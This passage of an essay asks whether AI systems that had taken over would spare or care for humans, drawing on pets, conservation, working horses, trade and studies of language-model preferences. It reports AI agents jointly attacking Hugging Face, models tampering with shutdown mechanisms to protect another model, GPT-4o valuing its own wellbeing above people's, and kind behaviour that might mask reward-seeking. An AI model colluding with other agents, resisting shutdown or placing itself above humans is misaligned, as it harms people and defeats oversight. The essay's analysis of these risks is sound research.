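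A later experiment found no overall effect even in dogs. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues tested 20 women and their dogs for *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019). In one session the owner cuddled her own dog for up to 15 minutes. In others she cuddled a dog she knew slightly, stroked her dog with an artificial hand while wearing dark glasses and looking away, or ignored her dog and petted a furry toy. Average oxytocin levels did not change significantly in any condition. Eight of the 20 dogs had a rise of more than 10% after cuddling with their owner, and eight had one after watching her pet the toy. Owners who reported a stronger attachment did not have a larger response. Stored urine samples gave inconsistent readings over time, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

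*Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) compared 10 wolves and 11 dogs that people had raised by hand and then kept in packs. Petting had no effect on oxytocin in either group, and both had higher levels after food than after seeing the person who raised them. But among 10 pet dogs, those that spent longer in contact with their owner had more oxytocin afterwards, while contact with a familiar acquaintance made no difference. The researchers concluded that life as a pet mattered more than domestication. They found no effect in the humans.

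The evidence for a hormonal loop is therefore weak, especially in people, and an AI would be in the owner's position rather than the pet's. People clearly do become attached to their pets, though. Brain scans of mothers show activity in many of the same areas when they see pictures of their child and of the family dog, according to the review *Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs*. This fits the idea that love for pets draws on parental care, which AI systems never evolved. But the results for pet dogs in the Austrian experiment suggest that experience can matter more than ancestry. An AI that helped one person for years and remembered all of it would have some of the relevant experience. Nobody knows whether it would develop anything like attachment, and a system that talks to millions of people at once may not form a special attachment to any of them.

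### What attachment buys

Americans spend roughly $150 billion a year on their pets, mostly on food, vets and other care for animals they know by name. They spend as much in about five hours as the international conservation projects described earlier received in an average year.

Attachment also affects the law. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, some people refused to leave without their animals, and the next year Congress required emergency plans to provide for household pets. In 2018 it banned the slaughter of dogs and cats for food, but the federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens. In South Korea, where farmers had long raised dogs for meat, keeping dogs as pets became common and eating them became unpopular. In 2024 the country's parliament voted to end the dog meat trade from 2027. Attachment can evidently win legal protection for a species, although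 this took decades and millions of pet dogs.

Loving an animal does not guarantee that it lives well. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* points out that in the countries where cats and dogs are most loved, people also abandon, neglect and needlessly put down huge numbers of them. Affection can also do harm, as when owners overfeed their pets or dress them up. The extreme case is animal hoarding, in which people who may be intensely attached to their animals keep them in conditions that cause suffering.

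### From one dog to other animals

Attachment to pets could protect far more animals if it made people care about other animals too. Psychologists call this the "pets as ambassadors" hypothesis. Amiot, Gagné and Bastian (2023), in *Exploring the role of our contacts with pets in broadening concerns*, tested it on 619 pet owners and 450 other adults in Canada, weighting both groups to match the country's population. Owners' attitudes to farm animals, wild animals and pests were warmer by 0.6 of a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Owners also felt more solidarity with animals in general.

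Their diets differed much less. Owners ate an average of 5.40 portions of meat a week and non-owners 6.15. The two groups did not differ significantly in the type of diet they followed or in how readily they accepted justifications for eating meat. Across the whole sample, the amount of pleasant contact people had with pets was almost unrelated to how much meat they ate. Owners ate three-quarters of a portion less a week than non-owners, but many dogs eat more than that.

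Other surveys also found that owners feel more for animals. *Childhood Attachment to Pets* (Hawkins and Williams, 2017) surveyed more than a thousand Scottish children aged 7 to 12 and found that those more attached to their pets had more positive attitudes to animals. *Relationship between emotional intelligence and empathy towards humans and animals* (Gómez-Leal, Costa and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 471 adults and found that pet owners scored higher on empathy for animals but not on any measure of empathy for humans. Amiot's team, however, found that owners had slightly warmer attitudes to groups of people other than their own, so the evidence on whether owners' concern extends to other people is mixed.

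None of these surveys can establish that having pets makes people care about animals. People who already like animals are more likely to get a dog, and it is easy to express concern on a questionnaire without acting on it. The changes in behaviour are small, and farmers in countries with many pet owners now slaughter more animals than ever. Pets may help other animals mainly by leading a few people to do a great deal for them. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a 2016 review of attitudes to farm animals, reports that people who have had a pet are more likely to be vegetarian or vegan and to support animal welfare groups.

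### Protection by a few

In 1967 the American primatologist Dian Fossey set up a camp among the mountain gorillas of Rwanda, where she became attached to a young male she called Digit. Poachers killed him in 1977, and she started a fund in his name to pay for patrols. Most people in Rwanda or America would never have thought to do this. The gorillas' survival owes much to the few people who did, and to the governments and tourists who later found reasons to help.

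A minority can also change the law for everyone. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, though most of them had presumably been buying such eggs. The majority had enough sympathy to approve the ban once animal welfare groups had put it on the ballot, but not enough to ask for it themselves. Charles Darwin described a slower version of this process in 1871, in a passage quoted in the review of human-animal bonds. He wrote that once a few people practise humanity to animals, it "spreads through instruction and example to the young".

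This kind of protection requires that some members of the powerful group care much more than the rest, that they have the freedom and resources to act, and that the others tolerate what they do. AI systems may not meet the first requirement, because a developer can train one model and run many copies of it, so a million AI agents might share one set of values. If that model has no regard for humans, there may be no copy that would protect them as Fossey protected gorillas.

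Suppose 1,000 AI agents hold power and each has a 1% chance of caring about humans. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one cares is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. If all 1,000 share one set of values, the probability stays at 1%. The probability therefore depends on how many independently formed sets of values exist and how likely each is to include care for humans.

| Chance that each set includes care for humans | 1 set | 5 sets | 20 sets | 1,000 sets |
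|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

AI systems probably have more than one set of values, since several developers already train competing models. But these developers use similar methods and much of the same human writing, and a flaw in those methods could leave all their models without regard for humans. Five companies might produce two or three independent sets of values. Copies of one model can also develop different values if they have different instructions, memories and further training. Identical twins disagree about many things, although they have separate experiences from childhood, while copies of a model start with the same training.

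The example leaves out a disadvantage of independent values. On average, 10 of the 1,000 agents care about humans whether their values are independent or shared. If their values are independent, almost certainly a few agents will care, but not a majority. With shared values, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 care. Independent values are much better for humans if a few sympathetic agents could secure some land and protect the people on it. But if the other 990 could overrule them, shared values give humans a better chance, though still a small one.

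The same calculation applies to malice. If each independent agent has a 1% chance of wanting to hurt people, at least one agent in a large population almost certainly will. Variation among humans also harms animals, since a single poacher can undo years of work by rangers. A uniform population of AI systems with kind values would have no equivalent of poachers, an advantage animals have never had with humans. Uniformity therefore makes the outcome for humans more extreme, and whether that is good or bad depends mostly on how likely the shared values are to be kind.

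The minority who care about animals have also had modest success. Campaigners have helped save gorillas and whales from extinction, but sanctuaries for farm animals hold a tiny fraction of the number people slaughter each year. Minorities have done best where the majority had little to lose. If AI systems had no minority sympathetic to humans, humans would lack a kind of protection that has helped gorillas a good deal but broiler chickens hardly at all.

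### Humans as pets

Some people take comfort from the idea that AI systems might be fond of humans and keep them. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the remark to argue that this would not be lucky. Whether being kept as pets would be lucky depends on how we judge it.

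Dogs are an encouraging precedent for human survival, since there may be a billion of them and only a few hundred thousand wolves. But most of those dogs roam streets and villages and breed without any owner deciding that they should, while owners neuter many of the dogs they keep as pets. If an AI controlled whether people had children, humanity would survive only if the AI wanted more people. An AI could be attached to particular people without wanting more. It could look after them until they died, and mourn them, without replacing them.

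Humans might also survive in a form they would not recognise as themselves. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an essay that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that liked something about humans would have many other preferences, which would influence how it acted on that liking. Even people who want to preserve nature might, given the power, remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or anaesthetise animals that parasites eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. The essay describes one AI that lets humanity change over time but steers the changes towards its own odd tastes, and another that holds people to the values of the 2020s for ever. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations rather than predictions,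 since they doubt that an AI would come to care about humans at all.

Dogs are better evidence for this argument than mosquitoes. People liked some traits of wolves, such as their loyalty and usefulness in hunting, and disliked others. Over thousands of years they bred dogs, which have more of the traits they liked, though some breeds, such as the pug, have trouble breathing. People also shot and poisoned wolves across most of Europe and the United States. If an AI treated humans the same way, it might breed many cheerful, obedient descendants of humans and leave only a few of the original humans alive in remote places.

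But people do not always prefer an improved version of an animal. Few owners would swap an old, smelly dog for a healthier one with better manners, because they love that dog. Some pay tens of thousands of dollars to clone a dead pet, hoping to get the same animal back, faults included. People also value wild animals as they are. The US government brought wolves back to Yellowstone National Park in 1995, even though this infuriated many ranchers and a friendlier animal would have caused less trouble. Conservationists in Scotland try to stop wildcats from breeding with house cats.

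Soares and Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people's restraint is largely untested, because they have never had the power to redesign a species at will. But this also weakens Soares and Yudkowsky's own example, since nobody has observed what humanity would do to nature with that power. The wolf example shows that people who like an animal may breed an altered version of it, but the old dog and the wildcat show that some kinds of liking make people resist such changes. Humans would need an AI to like them in this second way. Attachment to particular people is one of the more promising forms, because replacing the person with an improved version would defeat the purpose.

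Pets' welfare is among the best that humans give any animal. Their worst suffering comes from owners who are ignorant, short of money or bored, and from breeding for looks. A superintelligence could learn what humans need and easily afford to feed them, but it could still breed them to suit itself. People also kill many strays, as well as dogs that bite, so an animal's welfare depends heavily on having an owner and behaving well. Even so, a human with the life of a well-kept dog would be far better off than a broiler chicken, and probably better off than many humans have been.

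The hopeful reading fails on the question of freedom. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, on which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider their interests, whether or not it ever does. A kind owner still dominates a dog, because the owner could stop being kind and the dog could do nothing about it. Sparrow therefore holds that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans unfree unless they could effectively resist its decisions, or it was incapable of acting against their interests. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be incapable of this, and humans would have lost the power to resist in any AI takeover.

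Sparrow's standard is so strict that every outcome of a takeover fails it equally, even one in which the AI never interferes with anybody. A scale from the computer scientist Matt Jones is more useful for comparing those outcomes. His lecture about growing dependence on AI, *Will You Be AI’s Pet?* (Jones, 2026), describes the lives of several kinds of pet. Dogs have everything provided and make few choices, while fish live in a tank that keeps them healthy only as long as the equipment works. Cats have a home but can leave it, refuse what they are offered there and spend the night hunting. Sparrow's view implies that a cat with a cat flap is no freer than a goldfish, though most people would find it easy to choose between their lives.

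## Whether training gives AI systems regard for humans

AI systems did not evolve to look after babies, so any regard they have for humans, meaning concern for humans for their own sake, would have to come from training. This could be a great advantage, because people choose what AI systems learn from and which behaviour to reward. If developers can train AI systems to have regard for humans, it matters much less that these systems lack the instincts that lead humans to protect some animals.

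### How an AI could learn to care

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, which teaches it a good deal about human sympathy. They then train it to act as an assistant. Human raters, or other models that apply written principles, score its answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Answers that show contempt for the user score badly, so they become less likely.

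Companies also say they want their models to care about people. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so OpenAI does not intend to rely on care alone. It is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, since more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

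Dogs are an encouraging precedent. The people who first bred them from wolves knew nothing about genes or hormones. They kept the animals that behaved well around people, and the descendants of those animals seem genuinely fond of us. AI developers also select for friendly behaviour without fully understanding what produces it, and they can test a model in thousands of situations before releasing it. But dogs have only ever lived in a world that people run, so nobody knows how they would treat us if they were in charge, as AI systems would be after a takeover.

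### Why kind behaviour might not be care

Training rewards behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. A hotel receptionist who greets every guest warmly may like people or may just want to keep the job. Similarly, a model that cares about people and one that pursues only high scores could give the same answers during training and so receive the same rewards. The difference in motive would matter once the model could act as it chose without penalty.

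A model could also care about the wrong thing. Reed warblers feed whatever gapes and calls in their nest, which is usually their own chick but sometimes a cuckoo that has pushed out the warblers' eggs. An AI might likewise come to care about something that accompanied human welfare in training, such as thanks, high ratings or people saying they are satisfied. These are fairly good signs of welfare while people are free to complain, but an AI with decisive power could get many more thanks by drugging people or replacing them with programs that generate thanks.

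Seal pups and other appealing animals may have benefited from humans making mistakes like the warblers'. But humans would need an AI's concern to stay fixed on them even when easier objects of concern are available.

Language models have an advantage over warblers, which feed cuckoo chicks without recognizing that the chicks aren't their own. A model that has read millions of accounts of human lives has a detailed concept of human welfare and can tell a contented person from a drugged one. Training might attach the model's concern to that concept, but understanding people does not guarantee caring about them.

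An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI systems' helpfulness can extend to recipients nobody had in mind, including other AI systems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that agents joined in out of "a general inclination to help their peers". Some gave up points on their own tasks to try out techniques for the others. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo cite this finding in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) but think it unclear whether the agents cared about one another's welfare, since they may have treated the whole group as a single self. Whatever their motive, the agents' willingness to help one another did not stop them from breaking into people's computers.

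### Words and choices

Researchers can look for a model's motives by comparing its words with its actions, and the results make kind words weak evidence of regard for humans. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with the topics they chose to talk about and with what they did in a virtual environment. Words and behaviour agreed to a notable degree, though more in some models than in others, and changes to the set-up altered the responses. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 models' choices, cites an earlier study that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. It also suggests that developers' training objectives do not easily explain many of the preferences it found.

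*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether a model's internal states can influence its choices without appearing in the text. The researchers had models describe two made-up "zones". While a model processed the text about one zone, they added a pattern of internal activity associated with good or bad feelings. They then removed the pattern and let the model choose a zone. In five of seven models, the pattern reliably influenced the choice even when the visible text was identical. In the one model they followed through its training, the effect was small at first and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. This kind of training can therefore affect what drives a model's choices as well as how it talks. The experiment did not test whether such training makes a model care about people.

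### What GPT-4o would trade

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the best-known study of what language models value, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to find the probability that a model would choose one event over another.

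They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favoured it. Each outcome x has an average utility μx and a variance σx², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If the gap is as large as the square root below it, the probability is about 84%.

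To compare different goods, the researchers varied the amount N of each and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the model's utilities. Two amounts are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. For example, if both goods have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

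Other results in the study were more encouraging. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by physical force. Retraining a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers may therefore be able to correct bad preferences fairly easily, though later training could presumably undo the correction just as easily.

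All of these were answers to hypothetical questions with nothing at stake. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot reject the question as meaningless, and it is far from clear what GPT-4o's wellbeing would consist of. Berg and Kaiser cite a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which models' preferences about outcomes specific to AI were often incoherent. But the choices are not just noise. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a follow-up by Ren and colleagues that compared models' choices between experiences with their reports of how they felt, and found an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models.

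A more damaging criticism is that models' preferences depend on what they are doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on similar choices, presented either without context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in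 the other contexts.

The figure of 2.47 can't be read directly as an error on GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate, because it compares utilities, while the rate compares numbers of lives. But it makes any single exchange rate hard to trust. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the wellbeing comparison on 2026 models, so the evidence of apparent selfishness is limited to one old model, GPT-4o, and one way of asking.

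### The chimpanzee and the medicine

An AI might care about people because they are human or because of some quality they have, such as intelligence. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models dilemmas that can distinguish between these two reasons. A human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease, and there is only enough medicine for one. The descriptions of the human and the chimpanzee varied their mental capacity but kept their capacity to suffer the same. Each model answered every question 50 times, on a seven-point scale from definitely saving one to definitely saving the other. An earlier study had given the same dilemmas to 296 Americans.

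| Greater mental capacity | People | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Favoured the human | No preference |
| The human | Favoured the human | Six favoured the human, one had no preference |
| The chimpanzee | Favoured the human | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two had no preference |

People favoured the human every time. Most of the models chose by mental capacity and gave no extra weight to being human. An AI that had adopted human sympathies unchanged would not have answered this way.

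The same models appeared to value humans much more in another test, where they could save only one of two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. They nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 animals, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models assume humans have greater mental capacity than dogs and pigs. This fits both results, but the disease dilemmas also drew attention to mental capacity, and the models might have given as much weight to something irrelevant if the question had emphasised that instead. The questionnaires were probably also in the models' training data.

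The models had also learned, evidently from human writing, to treat the animals people eat differently from other animals. When Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, the models did so in a neutral or approving way 59.4% of the time. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused about 95% of the time. In a larger test, models recognised 86% of 1,003 statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% to be wrong.

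Newer models may also base their concern on something like mental capacity, at least when dealing with other AI systems. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build experiments that might harm the welfare of the models taking part, and named a different model as the subject each time. Across 66 subjects, Claude raised more concerns about larger models (rank correlation 0.86). It once reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and half a billion is very few.) Size predicted Claude's concern better than scores on a knowledge test did, so Claude tended to show more concern for large models than for equally capable small ones, much as elephants attract conservation money more easily than lizards do.

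### Whether AI systems side with each other

AI systems could also learn to favour their own kind, which would make humans outsiders. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while human raters chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for paper abstracts (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%). Only 13 human raters took part, and the language models are now several generations old.

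The models' preference for AI writing could reflect a shared taste in prose rather than favouritism. If it were favouritism, each model should have especially preferred its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. After allowing for how appealing each model's writing was and how much each model liked AI writing in general, he found that models favoured their own text by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points.

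Models can even be biased against text labelled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin asked 13 models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions in the same styles. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. With correct labels, this fell to 29.8%, and with swapped labels it rose to 64.1%. Human readers also favoured text they believed a person had written, but their bias was less than half as strong. The models had apparently learned people's prejudice against AI writing.

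Experiments with AI partners are less comforting. In one of Cassel and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources with a GPT model 51% of the time when it was labeled Claude, but with another Claude only 15% of the time when it was labeled GPT. Cassel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which all eight models acted to protect another model from shutdown, sometimes by tampering with the shutdown mechanism. But Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, treated other Groks worse than it treated other companies' models. And in a 2024 study of trust games, which Cassel and colleagues also cite, most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. These results don't show a settled loyalty to AI as a group, but humans would be unwise to rely on a bias that depends on a label.

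### Mental capacity as a measure of worth

People often defend the way they treat animals by saying that animals are less intelligent. Applied consistently, this defence is bad news for humans:

1. The greater a being's mental capacity, the more its interests matter.
2. A superintelligence would have far greater mental capacity than any human.
3. So human interests would matter far less than the superintelligence's own.
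4. A superintelligence that learned the first premise from people might treat humans accordingly.

How badly humans would do depends on how many humans and AIs there are. If an AI counted each human as a thousandth of itself, eight billion people would outweigh a million copies of the AI but not a hundred million. The number of AIs could also grow much faster than the number of humans, because copying software is much quicker than raising children.

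The usual reply is that moral standing has a threshold. The philosopher John Rawls held that people are full and equal members of society if they have two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, an idea of what makes life worth living. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compares this equality to points inside a circle. Some are nearer the centre, but all are equally inside. On this view, a genius has no more basic rights than anyone else, and a superintelligence would have no more than a genius. Humans stay inside the circle however intelligent other beings are, while chickens remain outside because they lack the two powers.

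Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue in *Artificial Persons* (2026) that an AI could in principle have both moral powers without being able to feel anything, and that it would then be a person with the same standing as humans. They do not think current systems qualify. They also tentatively hold that artificial and human persons would owe each other different things because their lives would be so different. This is reasonable if both sides can negotiate. After a takeover, though, the AI would decide on its own which differences mattered.

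A superintelligence would also decide where the threshold was. Humans set the present one, and they are the only species on Earth that clearly passes it. A superintelligence might instead require an ability no human has, such as being able to prove that it will keep its promises. Defenders of the threshold can answer that the two moral powers mark a real difference in kind. Humans can understand an agreement, object to how others treat them and give reasons, none of which a chicken can do. This would remain true however intelligent the AI was.

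That is a good argument about how a superintelligence should treat humans, but it helps them only if the superintelligence accepts it. Hume did not expect his imagined creatures to get justice, even though they might well have passed Rawls's test.

People don't apply the capacity argument very consistently either. By most accounts pigs are at least as clever as dogs, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that general agreement about pigs' sentience "doesn't do them much good". People often seem to decide what they want from an animal first and consider its intelligence afterwards. If AI systems did the same, their treatment of humans would depend less on their theory of moral status than on whether humans interfered with their goals.

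### A superintelligence's own principles

Van Belle lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One is close to the capacity argument and gives species with less sentience fewer privileges and resources. Van Belle gives it a high confidence rating, but also gives high ratings to a precautionary principle and an insurance principle. The precautionary principle protects any being that might be sentient, and the insurance principle preserves other species in case they have qualities a superintelligence cannot reproduce, such as the experience of living in a body. Van Belle has little confidence that greater sentience brings greater morality, partly because power corrupts, or that AI systems would favour humans for having made them.

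These principles conflict, and the ratings do not show which would prevail. People hold several of them at once. British law has recognised lobsters as sentient since 2022, but British restaurants still serve them. Even if the insurance principle prevailed, it would not protect many people, because a superintelligence could keep a few thousand humans, or detailed recordings of their brains, and lose very little that it wanted to preserve.

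Van Belle also assumes that the superintelligence has moral beliefs and acts on them, so the list offers little guidance about one that has none. The paper suggests that developers could remove as much hateful and violent material as possible from training data, and that humanity could improve its own behaviour to make a better impression. Researchers could test the effect of cleaner data on today's models.

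### What keeps the risk low today

Developers have no reliable way to check whether training has given a model regard for humans. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give models the goals their developers intend. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

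Alignment training may have worked better than anyone can currently confirm. But AI systems would have to be very capable to take over, so limited capability could not protect humans afterward. Humans would then depend much more on whatever regard for them training had produced.

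## Usefulness and shared needs: what humans could still offer an AI

A dairy farmer who feels nothing for cows still calls the vet when one is ill, because a sick cow gives less milk. Similarly, an AI with no regard for humans might keep them alive and healthy if it wanted something from them. How much this would protect them depends on what the AI wanted and for how long.

### Four kinds of use

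Animals serve people by providing products, labour and company, and by helping to maintain a habitat that people need too.

People keep most of their animals for products such as meat, eggs and milk. AI systems don't eat, so the closest equivalent humans could offer them would be information. An AI might want to learn from more human writing or study the people who write it. But it needs to record a piece of information only once, while a dairy farmer needs living cows every day to keep getting milk.

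AI systems currently depend on human labour. People mine the metals, make the chips and repair the power lines, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon run out of electricity. If an AI took over before it had enough robots to do this work, it would need millions of people to keep doing it, and might force them to. It would stop needing them once robots could build and repair other robots.

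An AI that had become attached to people would value their company. An AI might also enjoy watching humans without caring about their welfare, as crowds once enjoyed watching dancing bears.

Bees pollinate crops, so even people who dislike insects have a reason to want bees around. Humans maintain the power stations and data centres that are the closest thing AI systems have to a habitat, so AI systems may have a similar reason to want humans around. But this maintenance is another form of labour, and robots could take it over too.

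Labour is therefore the use most likely to carry over, at least for a while. Horses are the best-documented case of what happens to a large population of workers when machines replace them.

### The end of the working horse

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to figures that Kilby (2007) collected in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. The true fall was probably somewhat smaller, because the government surveys behind these figures overlooked horses kept for recreation.

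Horses had remained useful after earlier machines arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways ruined the stagecoach business between Liverpool and Manchester, which went from 29 coaches a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the railways also created a lot of work for horses, moving goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines small enough for cars and tractors were different because they could eventually do almost every job a horse did. Even so, the change took decades, and most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor in 1940.

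Past inventions created new jobs for the workers they displaced, but by 1900 they had done the same for horses. The railway had replaced horses in one job, and the internal combustion engine then replaced them in nearly all. Whether people keep finding new work depends on which of these AI resembles. A superintelligence with good robots would resemble the engine, because it could replace people in nearly every job.

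Most of the horses that tractors replaced were not slaughtered, at least at first. Csorba (1959), an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, reported in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that federally inspected plants slaughtered about 18,700 horses and mules in 1940, equal to 6% of that year's fall in the number on farms. By 1956 the figure was 185,000 a year, equal to 49% of the fall, mostly for dog and cat food. Since foals were also being born, slaughter was a smaller share of all deaths than these percentages suggest. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of affection, and bred fewer new ones.

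The decline in horse numbers took 45 years, less than two horse lifetimes. Human numbers could fall by 88% in the same way over about 130 years without anyone being killed, leaving under a billion people. This would be far better for the people alive at the start than a massacre, but the AI would have to be willing to wait that long.

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another essay accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the survival of horses is little comfort, because a population fall like the horses', of more than 80%, would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity. They think horses remain because people like them, and that there would be fewer if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. They conclude that humans would survive only if they stayed useful or if the AI cared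 about them. They rule out staying useful, because a superintelligence could always find a more productive way to arrange the matter and energy that humans use.

The history of horses after 1960 mostly supports their account. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* estimates that the United States had 6.65 million horses in 2023. Its foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that people now use horses mainly for sport, recreation and therapy, and attributes the recovery partly to the way horses "tug at the human heart". Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, but the number of mules, which few people ride for pleasure, never recovered.

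Some racehorse owners care much more about the sport than the horse, but they can't replace the horse with a motorcycle because the race has to be between horses. Humans could similarly keep a few jobs if an AI wanted something only a real human could provide, such as human conversation or a chess game with human mistakes. But the AI could probably satisfy that desire with a few thousand people.

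### Why people do not trade with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, replies that ants could do many things people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and checking behind walls for leaks. Grace estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

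People don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants. They also can't offer a simpler one, in which the ants leave the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. Both sides would gain from that, since killing ants takes effort. AI systems can already talk to humans, so they would not face this barrier. Grace adds that humans might eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans if humans and ants could communicate. She expects humans might still have some niche uses for a while after AI became very powerful.

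Horses are a better test of the trade argument than ants, because people and horses understand each other well enough to plough together. That cooperation helped keep horses numerous for thousands of years, but it stopped helping once tractors could plough more cheaply.

Communication could still save human lives if people were merely in an AI's way. Engineers who dam a valley cannot warn the squirrels living there, but an AI that wanted the valley could tell the people in it to leave, and most of them would. Asking them to move might well take less effort than killing them, and it would work as long as they had somewhere else to go.

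### A horse, a tractor and comparative advantage

Economists have a more general argument for trade, the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as their relative strengths differ. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse and a tractor. In a day, each can do one of two jobs:

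| | Ploughing | Hauling |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles |

A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles and the horse only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing, although the tractor ploughs five times as fast. A farmer with three acres to plough should have the horse plough one of them. This frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, in which it can haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

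Even the horse's best job may not cover the cost of keeping it. If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in an extra $2 a day. If its feed, stable and vet cost $3 a day, the farmer is better off without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline of horses but did not stop it.

Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. Textbook examples usually involve two countries whose workers will be there whether or not the countries trade, so nobody has to ask whether the workers produce enough to live on.

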